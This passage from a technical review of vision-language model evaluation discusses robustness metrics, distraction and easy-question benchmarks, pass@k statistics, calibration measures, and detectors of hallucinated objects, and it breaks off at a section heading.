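How robust a model seems can depend on whether the drop in its score is given in percentage points or as a share of the original score. In one OODBench test, GPT-4o had to recognise objects and then count them. Its recognition score fell from 94.8% on the unflagged items to 76.4% on the hard ones, and its counting score fell from 48.3% to 36.0%. Recognition lost more points (18 against 12), but counting lost a larger share of its original score (25% against 19%). The drop in points indicates how many more errors to expect,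 while the relative drop indicates how much of the original ability remains.

Relative losses in accuracy should also account for guessing. On OODBench's yes-or-no questions, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from 92.0% to 65.1%, a relative loss of 29%. But guessing scores 50% on such questions, so GPT-4o's advantage over guessing shrank from 42 points to 15, a loss of 64%.

VLM-RobustBench uses the blind baseline for a similar correction:

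relative corruption error = (original accuracy − accuracy with distortion) / (original accuracy − blind baseline).

A relative error of 100% means that the model is no more accurate with the distorted image than with no image. On MMBench, the sixfold enlargement removed 66% of the accuracy gained from having an image. The measure becomes unstable when images add little. On MMMU-Pro, they raised Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy by only 7.1 points, and its average relative error was −6.8%, as if distortions improved its answers, but the difference was only half a point, or about three of the 532 questions. The same model has a relative error above 100% for the sixfold enlargement, which Saxena and colleagues call "truly adversarial", but its accuracy was only about 0.3 points lower than with no image.

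A model that gets more information from images has more accuracy to lose when they are distorted, so a larger loss doesn't always make it the worse choice. On distorted images from MMMU-Pro, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B lost an average of 3.8 points and the direct version lost about half a point. But the reasoning version started at 50.0% and the direct version at 35.2%, so the reasoning version still scored much higher on the distorted images.

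### True but irrelevant content

Real pictures often contain irrelevant content, such as an advertisement on a chart or a note in the margin of a geometry problem. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, tested how models cope with it. They began with 800 questions from two mathematics benchmarks and MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro. For 100 of them, experts added something to the picture that was true and plausible but irrelevant to the question. GPT-5.5 used these examples to write editing instructions for the rest, and an image generator carried them out. People checked every result and kept 506 pictures in which the correct answer had not changed.

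The main comparison is between ordinary models and versions of them that further training has taught to reason at length:

| Model | Original picture | With distraction | Drop (points) | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.0% | 73.7% | 6.3 | 92.1% |
| – R1-OneVision | 71.9% | 61.3% | 10.7 | 85.2% |
| – MM-Eureka | 81.6% | 71.9% | 9.7 | 88.1% |
| – MMR1 | 83.4% | 75.3% | 8.1 | 90.3% |
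| – Vision-R1 | 77.1% | 66.0% | 11.1 | 85.6% |
| – OpenVLThinker | 82.2% | 69.4% | 12.8 | 84.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.8% | 83.6% | 1.2 | 98.6% |
| – thinking version | 85.0% | 81.0% | 4.0 | 95.3% |
| GPT-4o | 76.7% | 69.2% | 7.5 | 90.2% |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 78.1% | 3.6 | 95.6% |

All six reasoning versions lost more accuracy on the distracting pictures than the models they came from. MMR1's extra loss was small, at 1.8 points or about nine questions, and it still scored higher than its base model on these pictures. The other five lost more in both absolute and relative terms, and each scored below its base model. On the same 506 questions, the reasoning versions kept on average 1.3 percentage points more of their accuracy than the base models under blur, noise and similar damage, but 5.0 points less with distractions.

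Sun and colleagues suggest that a long chain of reasoning gives a model more chances to pick up an irrelevant detail and build on it. GPT-5 mentioned the added content in 9% of its correct answers and 53% of its wrong ones. This fits their explanation, but a model might also mention everything in the picture because it can't solve the problem.

The 506 questions are not a typical sample. Qwen2.5-VL answered 80.0% of the originals correctly, compared with an average of 46.6% on the full mathematics benchmarks that supplied some of them. The image generator may also have changed small details that the checkers overlooked. Testing on control pictures, redrawn by the same generator with nothing added, would show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from redrawing alone.

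The newer models in the table lost less than the older ones. Qwen3-VL dropped 1.2 points, compared with 6.3 for Qwen2.5-VL, and GPT-5 dropped 3.6, compared with 7.5 for GPT-4o. Reasoning versions of the older models lost more, so the improvement must come from something else in the newer models' training or design.

### Predicting which model will fail

If models differ in what misleads them, the best model on a general test may be a poor choice for a particular job. Suppose a building inspector uses a model to check whether safety equipment is in place. If an extinguisher is missing, the scene around its empty bracket could still lead the model to report one. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, compared how 18 models ranked on questions about random objects and on questions about objects that the scene suggests. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.15, so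 a model's rank on the first set of questions was almost no help in predicting its rank on the second.

Their method predicts a model's error on a new kind of image without running the model there:

predicted error = ordinary error + Σ (reliance on a cue × share of questions on which the cue misleads).

Suppose model A has an ordinary error rate of 5%, which rises by 30 percentage points when the scene is misleading, while model B starts at 8% and rises by only 10 points. If the scene is misleading in 10% of the questions, the predicted overall error rates are 8% for A and 9% for B. If it is misleading in 80% of them, they are 29% and 16%. B is the better choice when more than 15% of the questions have misleading scenes.

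To measure how much models rely on the scene, Mohammad and Younis took 100 labelled photographs and erased an object from each, leaving the objects that usually appear with it, such as the keyboard beside an erased mouse. They asked models whether the erased object was there, then asked about an unrelated absent object in the same edited picture and subtracted the second error from the first. Because both questions concern the same picture, differences between photographs can't affect the result as they can in SpurLens. Traces of the editing also affect both questions. In a check on two models, harmless edits changed the answers about a tenth as much as erasing the object did.

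The other ingredient is the share of misleading questions in the new setting. A detector estimates it, and solving the earlier formula for an imperfect judge corrects for the detector's errors:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

If the detector flags half the questions, catches 80% of the misleading ones and wrongly flags 10% of the others, the true share of misleading questions is (0.5 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1), or 57%. Measuring the detector's error rates takes 650 to 1,200 labelled examples from the new setting.

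Mohammad and Younis registered their predictions before testing on new images, with questions of which 80% were misleading. On two large photograph collections, Objects365 and OpenImages, the model with the lowest ordinary error was wrong 30.4% of the time, and the model their method chose was wrong 18.8% of the time. On COCO, the method made almost no difference (6.4% against 6.6%), although they had predicted an improvement.

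A simpler rule, always picking the model with the fewest false alarms on POPE's co-occurring objects, did just as well as the new method on the original test sets from these two collections. This is presumably because most of the questions were about absent objects, which favours models that tend to answer "no". Over a wider range of test sets, the rule's pick averaged 4.4 points behind the best model, compared with 2.2 for the new method's. Testing every candidate on 650 labelled examples came within 0.4 points of the method on Objects365 and OpenImages. The method saves effort mainly when there are many candidates and many settings.

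A model picked at random from the candidates was wrong on 7.7% of the new misleading questions from COCO, 28.3% of those from OpenImages and 25.4% of those from Objects365, although the researchers had chosen the questions in much the same way. COCO is one of the most common sources of training data for vision-language models, which may explain part of the difference. The other collections also cover more kinds of object and may contain more labelling mistakes. Still, POPE, ORIC-Bench and much of SpurLens rely on COCO photographs, so their error rates may underestimate how often models fail on other images.

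## Comparing models with people on easy images, and over repeated tries

Most of the error rates so far come from models released between 2023 and early 2026, often tested on pictures chosen to cause errors. Images that people find easy can show whether the strongest models of late 2026 still fail at basic tasks. If people can answer a question from the image, a model's wrong answer can't be blamed on missing evidence. Some of the distorted pictures in VLM-RobustBench lacked the evidence needed to answer.

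### Simple questions in families of four

*Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts. One picture shows coffee mugs, and the model has to count those in front that aren't steaming. Another shows a neon sign, and the model has to list the colour of the third letter of each word. The prompts form 136 families. Each family has one original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

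On a single try, the top five models answered 96–98% of the prompts correctly. They passed an average of 85.8% of the families, where passing meant answering every variant correctly on all four tries. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on both measures, with 97.8% of prompts on a single try and 92.4% of families. The weakest of the 18 models passed 18.6% of families.

Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. Models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of all wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23%, so most of these perception errors are not object hallucinations in the sense of POPE. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the test contains 316 image prompts and 228 text prompts, so models made about twice as many errors per image prompt as per text prompt, or more if some of the remaining 27% of errors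 also involved images.

Longer reasoning helped the models far less with visual perception than with text and symbols. One possible reason is that more reasoning can't correct a miscount if the model never goes back to the image.

### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures describe how a model does over k tries at the same prompt. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one try is right. The second, pass^k, is the probability that all of them are. If each try has the same chance p of being right, independently of the others, then

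pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k.

For p = 97% and k = 4, pass@4 is above 99.999% and pass^4 is 88.5%. Pass@4 is the better measure for someone who can check the answers and keep a good one, while pass^4 matters for a program that acts on every answer without checking.

Kelly and colleagues sampled six answers to each prompt. If c of n answers are right, the usual estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain no error:

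pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With five of six answers right, pass^4 is 5/15, or one third. A single error in six tries therefore costs a prompt two thirds of its score.

The headline figure of 85.8% is "family pass^4", which requires a model to answer correctly on all 16 tries, four at each of four prompts. The corresponding "family pass@4" was 100% for all of the top five. Faisal describes it as solving a family at least once. If that means one right answer out of 16 is enough, the standard is very lenient, because a model could fail three of the four prompts every time and still pass.

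### What independent errors would predict

If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it passes a family with probability 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%. The top five models averaged 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 92% of families, compared with a predicted 0.978¹⁶, or 70%. The models failed far fewer families than independent errors would produce, so their errors must cluster on certain prompts.

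The difference between images and text explains almost none of this clustering. With 73% of the errors on the image prompts, the error rates would be about 3.8% for images and 1.9% for text, and the predicted share of families passed would rise only from 61% to 62%. The errors must therefore cluster on particular pictures and questions.

Two invented models, both right 97% of the time, show how strong the clustering has to be. The first always fails the same 3% of prompts and never fails the others. If those prompts are scattered at random over the families, it passes 0.97⁴ of them, or 89%. The second is right half the time on 6% of the prompts and always right on the rest. Its chance of four right answers is 1/16 on a difficult prompt, so it passes

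(0.94 + 0.06 × 1/16)⁴ ≈ 79%

of families. The observed 86% lies between the two. It fits a model that handles the great majority of simple prompts almost perfectly and has serious trouble with a few per cent of them. Variants of a difficult question are probably difficult too, which would put several of these prompts in the same family and raise the share of families passed.

A model's overall accuracy of 97% is a poor guide to its reliability on almost any single task. A model that has read a certain kind of gauge correctly many times is probably more than 97% reliable on it. Asking again about a picture the model got wrong helps less than the pass@k formula implies, because the second try is likely to fail too.

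There is no matching figure for people over 16 tries. At least three of four human raters answered each original question correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the top five models. If people's errors were independent, they would pass only 0.908¹⁶, or 21%, of families. That is surely too low, since people also find some questions harder than others, but it would be wrong to assume they would pass every family. On this test, the best models make fewer mistakes than a person answering once, but it is surprising which questions they still get wrong.

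### Questions that some model has already failed

How the questions were chosen also affects these scores. In May and June 2026, Kelly and colleagues asked each of five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, every candidate question four times. They kept a question only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong and a failure would look absurd to an ordinary person.

An invented example shows how much such a filter can raise the error rate. Suppose that models have an error rate of 0.1% on 900 of 1,000 simple questions and 20% on the other 100, which is 2.1% overall. The filter keeps nearly all of the 100 difficult questions and about 18 of the 900 easy ones. A new model with the same weaknesses will then have an error rate of 17% on the remaining questions, about eight times its rate on the full set.

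The error rate of 2–4% on Humanity's First Exam is therefore probably higher than the best models' error rate on simple questions in general. The filter is useful for finding weaknesses, because models would make very few errors on a random sample of simple questions. It may also affect the ranking. Two of the five models in the filter came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models share weaknesses with their predecessors, the filter puts Google and Anthropic at a slight disadvantage.

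*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a more heavily filtered set of short-answer questions about images, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. The researchers kept a question only if three people each answered it correctly on their own, and dropped any that a model could answer from the text alone. They then removed the questions that models had already mastered, which left 2,876.

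The best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% of the questions, followed by Qwen3.8-Max with 63.9%. These figures are pass@3, meaning a model got credit if any of three tries was right, so its accuracy on a single try must have been lower. Results varied greatly by skill. GPT-6 Astra solved 83.4% of the questions about fine differences between things but only 27.5% of the counting questions, and no model did better at counting.

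This set was built so that people would score 100% and models would do badly. If the last filter removed one question for every one it kept, and GPT-6 Astra could solve all the removed questions, it would score about 83% on the unfiltered set. The comparison between skills is more informative than the total score. Counting stayed much harder than the other skills even though the same filter applied to all of them, which agrees with the results of Humanity's First Exam and the earlier tests with several images.

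### Figures hidden in pictures

A picture can also be hard because of how its parts fit together. In *GestaltBench*, Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 2,813 pictures with a hidden or altered subject. Some show an animal made of typed symbols or a few black patches. Others contain a word hidden in a landscape, a figure in coloured dots or a mirrored phrase. In one picture, cats are arranged to spell two words, and a model that describes only the cats gets no credit.

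The models averaged 18.7% over 12 kinds of picture, and the best reached 29.7%. On 800 ordinary photographs of animals, the average was 78.4%. The researchers had made the symbol and black-patch pictures from these same photographs, so for at least those two kinds, the models could usually identify the animal in the original photograph but not in the altered picture.

People also find these pictures hard. Seven participants scored 66.4% on a sample, even though the researchers had removed pictures whose subject people couldn't recognise. Some items also require knowledge of Chinese idioms or the name of a person in an abstract portrait. The scoring accepts only the hidden subject, so an accurate description of the visible scene counts as a failure. GestaltBench is good evidence that people are better at this kind of grouping, but it has little bearing on how often a model will misread an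 ordinary photograph.

### What a scene implies

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gap between people and models on questions that people find easy. Its 522 tasks, 288 with images and 234 with videos, require inferring something that is implied but not shown directly, such as whether a car will fit between two others. Annotators wrote 3,466 tasks, and reviewers rejected 85% of them over three rounds, mostly because the answer was disputable or because seeing a detail was enough to answer. The paper doesn't describe removing tasks that models could solve, so its gap is less likely than HumanSightBench's to result from selecting tasks that models fail.

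Twenty people answered 93.1% of the tasks correctly. GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, answered 53.6%. Without the images and videos it scored 6.6%, so the tasks clearly pass the check for a blind baseline. The results for two model series, from newest to oldest, show rapid but irregular progress:

| | All tasks | Images only |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.1% | 94.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.6% | 45.5% |
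| GPT-6 Sol | 31.2% | 31.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.0% | 28.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.6% | 51.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.5% | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.5% | 27.2% |

The margins of error are about 3 to 4 points, so the improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol could be chance, but the next improvement is too large for that. Luna, a smaller model, did not improve from GPT-5.6 (21.6%) to GPT-6 (21.0%). Improvements within a few model versions make it hard to argue that the gap between models and people is inherent, but the best model is still 40 points behind.

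Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 failed answers by cause. They attributed 53% to perception, 41% to a wrong inference about something hidden or unstated, and 5% to faulty logic. "Perception" includes judging size and which way something faces. The two most common single causes were missing the decisive visual cue (21%) and misidentifying an object, a person or a person's role (20%).

The models also tended to fail in the same way. On tasks that at least five models failed, typically 80% of those models failed for the same reason. *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), by Elorian, one of the two companies behind the benchmark, gives six examples, presumably chosen because they are striking. In one, a striped flag shows that the wind is blowing towards the camera. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered on all three tries that it was blowing from right to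 left.

Some of the gap may come from the scoring, because an answer has to meet every criterion the annotators set, and another model, Claude Opus 5, judges whether it does. But the human participants also gave free-form answers, and the wrong answers in Elorian's examples are definite enough that even a lenient judge would reject them.

### How the viewing conditions change people's scores

A human score can be as misleading as a model's. *HumanVQA*, a paper from a team at the California Institute of Technology, reviewed 101 papers that introduced visual question-answering benchmarks. Half gave no human score. Only one mentioned a time limit for the people it tested, and only one mentioned their screen resolution.

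To find out how much such details matter, the team took 960 questions at random from ten existing benchmarks and reduced each to two possible answers. In the main study, 120 people answered them under four conditions. The figures are for the 100 who took part online:

| Image shown for | Question shown | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | after the image | 66.9% |
| 80 milliseconds | before and after | 68.7% |
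| as long as they liked | after the image | 75.8% |
| as long as they liked | before and after | 81.0% |

Of 20 models, 13 did better than people who glimpsed the image, but only six did better than people who knew the question and took their time. A paper could therefore report the same model as better or worse than people depending on how the people were tested, which most papers leave out. The fairest comparison is with people who knew the question and took their time, because a vision-language model also receives the question and the whole image together.

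Even in that condition, people did worse than they can. Participants saw images at most 6.7 inches wide and couldn't zoom in. On V*, a test of finding small things in large pictures, they scored 60.6%, whereas the benchmark's own paper reports 98.95% for people. Each model correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that most people got wrong. For the eleven strongest models that write answers, V* and two other benchmarks with fine detail supplied 76% of these questions, but only 30% of all the questions. Much of the models' advantage on those benchmarks probably came from the small display, because a model receives the image file itself.

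The choice of task can also reverse a comparison. On HumanVQA, GPT-6 Luna outscored even people who knew the question and took their time, but it scored 21.0% on Humanity's Sixth Sense, where people scored 93.1%. Part of this difference comes from the answer format. When the HumanVQA team restored the original answer options for 192 questions, accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points for people and by 18 to 26 points for models.

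### Few easy questions defeat nearly every model

HumanVQA also provides the best evidence against the idea that current models share many absurd weaknesses. Of the 960 questions, 518 were answered correctly by nearly everyone under the last condition, and only two of those were missed by nine or more of the eleven strongest models. The team chose its questions at random from the benchmarks, without first checking which ones models fail, so this result avoids the main problem with Humanity's First Exam and HumanSightBench. The result is more impressive because the eleven models include small and older ones such as Qwen2.5-3B.

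But with two possible answers, the count detects only questions that mislead most models towards the same wrong answer. If eleven models all guess at random, the chance that at least nine are wrong is

(55 + 11 + 1) / 2¹¹ ≈ 3.3%.

If every model were only guessing on about 60 questions, that would therefore be enough to produce the two that the team found. The real number is probably much smaller, given how well the best models did overall. The count also excludes questions that one model gets wrong and the others get right, and someone who uses a single model will meet those errors too. The clustering in Humanity's First Exam suggests that a model repeats such errors whenever it gets the same kind of picture, even if a different model would answer correctly.

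## Testing whether a model's confidence warns of its errors

When a model answers 97% of simple questions correctly, its user still has to recognise the 3% it gets wrong. If the model gives low confidence when it is likely to be wrong, a person can check those answers or a program can withhold them. Fluent wording doesn't provide this warning, because models describe missing images in confident detail, as mirages show. Evaluators therefore have to measure confidence separately and compare it with how often the answers are right.

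### Four ways to read confidence

Word probabilities are the easiest source of confidence estimates to obtain, because the model already computes them as it writes. A high probability p for the chosen word suggests confidence, and the entropy, −Σ p log p over all possible words, measures how widely the probability is spread. But both numbers measure confidence in a word rather than in a fact, so a model that is certain what a piece of furniture is may still divide its probability between "sofa" and "couch".

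An evaluator can also ask the model to state its confidence, for instance on a scale from 0 to 10. Otherwise, doubt shows mainly in hedges such as "it looks like", which are uncommon. In tests of language models, *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found hedges in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones.

Agreement between samples is a third measure of confidence. The evaluator asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and checks how often the answers match. This works even for closed models, but every extra answer takes as much compute as the first. It also can't expose an error that the model makes every time, and the clustering of errors in Humanity's First Exam suggests that such errors are common.

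Finally, some methods use the model's internal states, such as its attention weights, which set how much each new word draws on each visual token and each earlier word. These methods require access to the model's internals.

### Calibration error and the area under the ROC curve

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare this to weather forecasting: among the days with a 70% forecast of rain, it should rain on about 70%. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts the answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

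ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy of group − confidence of group|.

Suppose that a model gives 100 answers with these (invented) results:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 10 | 80% | 15 points | 7.5 |
| 75% | 30 | 18 | 12 | 60% | 15 points | 4.5 |
| 55% | 20 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 5 points | 1.0 |

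The ECE is 13 points, or 0.13, and the model is overconfident in every group.

To use confidence as a warning, one sets a threshold and flags every answer below it. The ROC curve plots the share of wrong answers flagged against the share of right answers flagged at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

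The table contains 68 right and 32 wrong answers, which makes 2,176 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 40 × 22 + 18 × 10 = 1,060 pairs, and 716 pairs are ties, which count as half. The AUROC is (1,060 + 358) / 2,176, or 0.65.

A model's confidence can be perfectly calibrated and still give no warning of its errors. If the model gave its three groups confidences of 80%, 60% and 50%, the ECE would be zero but the AUROC would still be 0.65. If it gave every answer a confidence of 68%, the ECE would again be zero, but the AUROC would be 0.5, no better than chance. The hedges in *Wrong with Confidence* had an AUROC of 0.56.

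*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives two real cases of poor calibration. On 2,000 general questions about images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an average confidence of 99.9% but an accuracy of 55.6%, for an ECE of about 0.44. On a COCO test, the small model SmolVLM2-500M was right 92.2% of the time but mostly had confidences between 37% and 63%, for an ECE of 0.43. The two ECEs are nearly equal, although Qwen was overconfident and SmolVLM2 was underconfident. The paper concludes that Qwen's confidence can't separate right from wrong answers, because all 2,000 fall in the top confidence group. This doesn't quite follow, since that group runs from 90% to 100% and could hide useful differences, such as between 99.5% and 99.99%. The AUROC of the unrounded values would show how well confidence separates right from wrong answers.

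### Stated confidence after calibration training

Training can greatly reduce calibration error. *VL-Calibration* (2026) lowered the ECE of Qwen3-VL models from 0.421 to 0.098 by teaching them to state separate confidences for what they see and how they reason. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) asked whether models trained this way assess their own work, since a model could also get a low ECE by learning how often it is right on each type of question.

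They compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model before and after this training, using mathematics questions with images. They replaced one part of the model's written response with a different version and measured how much the distribution of its stated confidence changed. When they replaced the description of the image, the distribution hardly changed in about 40% of cases before the training and 82–90% after it. When they replaced the final answer, it hardly changed in 58–72% of cases before the training and 78–89% after it.

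Some of this insensitivity may be reasonable, because the model still has the image and need not rely on its own description. The trained model also gives two scores, and the researchers averaged the changes in both, which makes a change in one look smaller.

They also looked at the model's confidence after phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck", which appeared in 22.5% of the responses before the training and 57.2% after it. Confidence didn't systematically fall at these points. It doesn't always need to, because a second look may confirm an answer or correct a mistake. But in one example from before the training, the model rated its confidence 9 out of 10 after a string of self-corrections that ended in a wrong answer.

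### Why scoring only right and wrong rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace part of the overconfidence to the way developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores higher on average than abstaining, however small p is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining. Developers use such scores to choose data and training methods, and so tend to select models that guess. OpenAI's own summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, adds that the tests don't cause hallucinations directly.

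In their account, errors begin earlier, when the model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model at this stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later errors are not inevitable, because a system can decline the questions it can't answer correctly.

As a remedy, they propose to state a confidence threshold t with each question. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). The average score for answering is then

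p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The 2025 paper misstates the penalty for 75% as 2.)

Suppose that the question is "Is there a dog in the image?" and that a sofa hides everything except a furry shape. If such shapes turn out to be dogs 70% of the time, answering "yes" has these average scores:

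| Threshold | Penalty | Average score for "yes" | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.70 | answer |
| 50% | 1 | 0.40 | answer |
| 75% | 3 | −0.20 | abstain |
| 90% | 9 | −2.00 | abstain |

On a yes-or-no question, the more likely answer has at least a 50% chance of being right, so with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, abstaining is never better than giving that answer. A test like POPE would need a larger penalty to reward models for abstaining when they are unsure.

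The rule also works only if the model can judge its own chances of being right. A model that has a 70% chance but estimates it at 95% will answer at every threshold in the table and lose points. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) found such overconfidence in Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They gave the models 4,326 factual questions without images and stated the scoring rule in the prompt. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering.

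They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. With no stated penalty for wrong answers, Gemini 3 Pro's right answers fell from 71% to 61% of the questions, while its wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9%. If each right answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one, the average score rises from 0.43 to 0.52, even though accuracy falls by ten points.

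### What the argument leaves open about images

Kalai and colleagues' argument explains why a model answers when it should abstain, but not why it is wrong about something in plain view. Birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn, but a picture usually shows whether a dog is present. The theory allows for errors from unfamiliar inputs and from models that represent a task badly, but it doesn't predict which images will cause them. For example, it doesn't explain why a model would falsely report a hydrant more often in a street scene than in a random one.

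Free descriptions are also a poor fit. A model that mentions a nonexistent fork could have left it out without admitting any doubt, and doing so would have improved its CHAIR score. Guessing helps only if the scoring also rewards coverage.

Vision-language models rarely abstain when given the chance. In *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) added the option "None of the above" to multiple-choice questions designed to cause hallucinations. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it 0.27% of the time and InternVL2.5-8B never did, although both got more than a quarter of such questions wrong. Telling the models to choose it when unsure raised the rates only to about 5% and 0.5%, respectively. However, every question had a correct option, so "None of the above" was always false, and the models might have chosen "I'm not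 sure" more often.

### Conflict and ignorance in the last layer

If models seldom admit doubt, a detector may still find signs of it in their internal states. The method that Huang and colleagues propose, called EUQ, uses the last step before the model chooses a word, in which it combines a list of internal features into a score for every possible word. EUQ treats each feature as evidence for or against each word j and adds up the evidence on each side. Conflict is high when the same word has strong evidence both for and against it. Ignorance is

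Σⱼ exp(−evidence against word j),

which is high when the model has little evidence to rule words out. Both are averaged over the words of the response. The calculation needs no training and takes a few milliseconds at most.

The researchers tested it on four models with up to about 8 billion parameters. The hallucination questions came from POPE and from R-Bench, which asks about relations between objects. Another 1,300 yes-or-no questions used out-of-distribution images, which differ from ordinary photographs in style or quality. The average AUROCs were:

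| Signal | Hallucination questions | Out-of-distribution images |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 0.761 | 0.894 |
| Ignorance | 0.657 | 0.948 |
| Entropy of word probabilities | 0.742 | 0.666 |
| Agreement between ten samples | 0.624 | 0.585 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that hallucinations come from conflict and that out-of-distribution errors come from ignorance. The average results fit this, but results vary by model. For InternVL2.5, conflict had an AUROC of only 0.611 on the hallucination questions, compared with 0.768 for ignorance and 0.755 for entropy. Conflict also beats entropy by only two points on average.

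On out-of-distribution images, the AUROC for ignorance is almost suspiciously high, at 0.997 or above in three of the four models. Two of these three, DeepSeek-VL2 and Qwen2.5-VL, answered only 35% and 27% of the questions correctly, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy can fall this low if most of the right answers are the same word, "yes" or "no", and the model usually gives the other one. Any score that differs between "yes" and "no" would then separate right answers from wrong ones without measuring uncertainty. Measuring how well the answer word alone predicts errors would test this explanation.

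### HaloProbe and the position of a word

Some methods for detecting hallucinated objects in free-form descriptions assume that a model attends less to the image when it names an absent object. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) found that this is true on average for LLaVA-1.5-7B, but the difference disappears or reverses for most individual positions in the caption. Attention to the image falls as a caption goes on, and hallucinated objects tend to come late.

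Averaging over a whole caption can mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose that average attention is 10 for real objects and 11 for hallucinated ones early in the caption, and 4 and 5 later on. If 80% of the real objects come early and 80% of the hallucinated ones come late, the overall averages are 8.8 for real objects and 6.2 for hallucinated ones. Hallucinated objects get more attention at both stages but less overall, an effect known as Simpson's paradox.

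HaloProbe therefore estimates two probabilities that an object is real. One, g, comes only from the word's position and how often the caption repeats the object. The other, f, comes from a network that reads detailed attention weights and word probabilities. The researchers balance its training examples so that position and repetition alone don't reveal the answer. The combined probability is

fg / [fg + (1 − f)(1 − g)].

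If f is 60%, an object that appears early and often, with g = 90%, gets a combined probability of 93%, while an object with g = 50% stays at 60%.

HaloProbe detected hallucinated objects in LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions of COCO images with an AUROC of 0.935 and an accuracy of 90.0%. The best earlier method had an AUROC of 0.902 and an accuracy of 84.5%, but those figures come from that method's own paper, which used a different sample of images. HaloProbe's accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, since its precision and recall imply that about 84% of the mentioned objects were real, and a detector that never gave a warning would be right that often. The same figures imply that HaloProbe caught only about 61% of the hallucinated mentions.

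Much of HaloProbe's benefit comes from position and repetition. When Zohrabi and colleagues used it to correct captions, 19% of the captions still named an absent object. Without the detailed attention weights the share was 22%, and without position and repetition it was 36%.

### Reading the image through the instruction

*Instruction Lens Score* (Lai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) draws evidence of a model's errors from its internal vectors for the words of the user's request. These vectors can contain information from the whole image even when no word in the request names an object, as in "Please describe the image in detail". The method applies the model's word-choosing step to the vectors to see which words they make likely. In one example, the vectors for parts of the image wrongly indicated a bag, while those for the instruction gave it a low probability.

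The score has two parts. One multiplies the highest probability that any instruction word gives the object by the similarity between the object's vector and the best-matching parts of the image. The other compares the object's vector with the instruction vectors that favour it most. The method needs no training and adds about a tenth of a second to LLaVA-1.5's two seconds per caption. The table shows its AUROC, with that of the best rival in brackets:

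| Test | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| COCO descriptions | 0.869 (0.832) | 0.810 (0.754) |
| Objects365 descriptions | 0.763 (0.722) | 0.774 (0.708) |
| POPE questions | 0.839 (0.701) | 0.754 (0.735) |
| CLEVR questions on colour, material and position | 0.623 (0.519) | 0.777 (0.730) |

The lead is fairly consistent, though for Qwen3-VL on POPE it is only two points over plain entropy. The main comparisons don't include the position of the word, which is a strong baseline.

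### A detector that ignores the image

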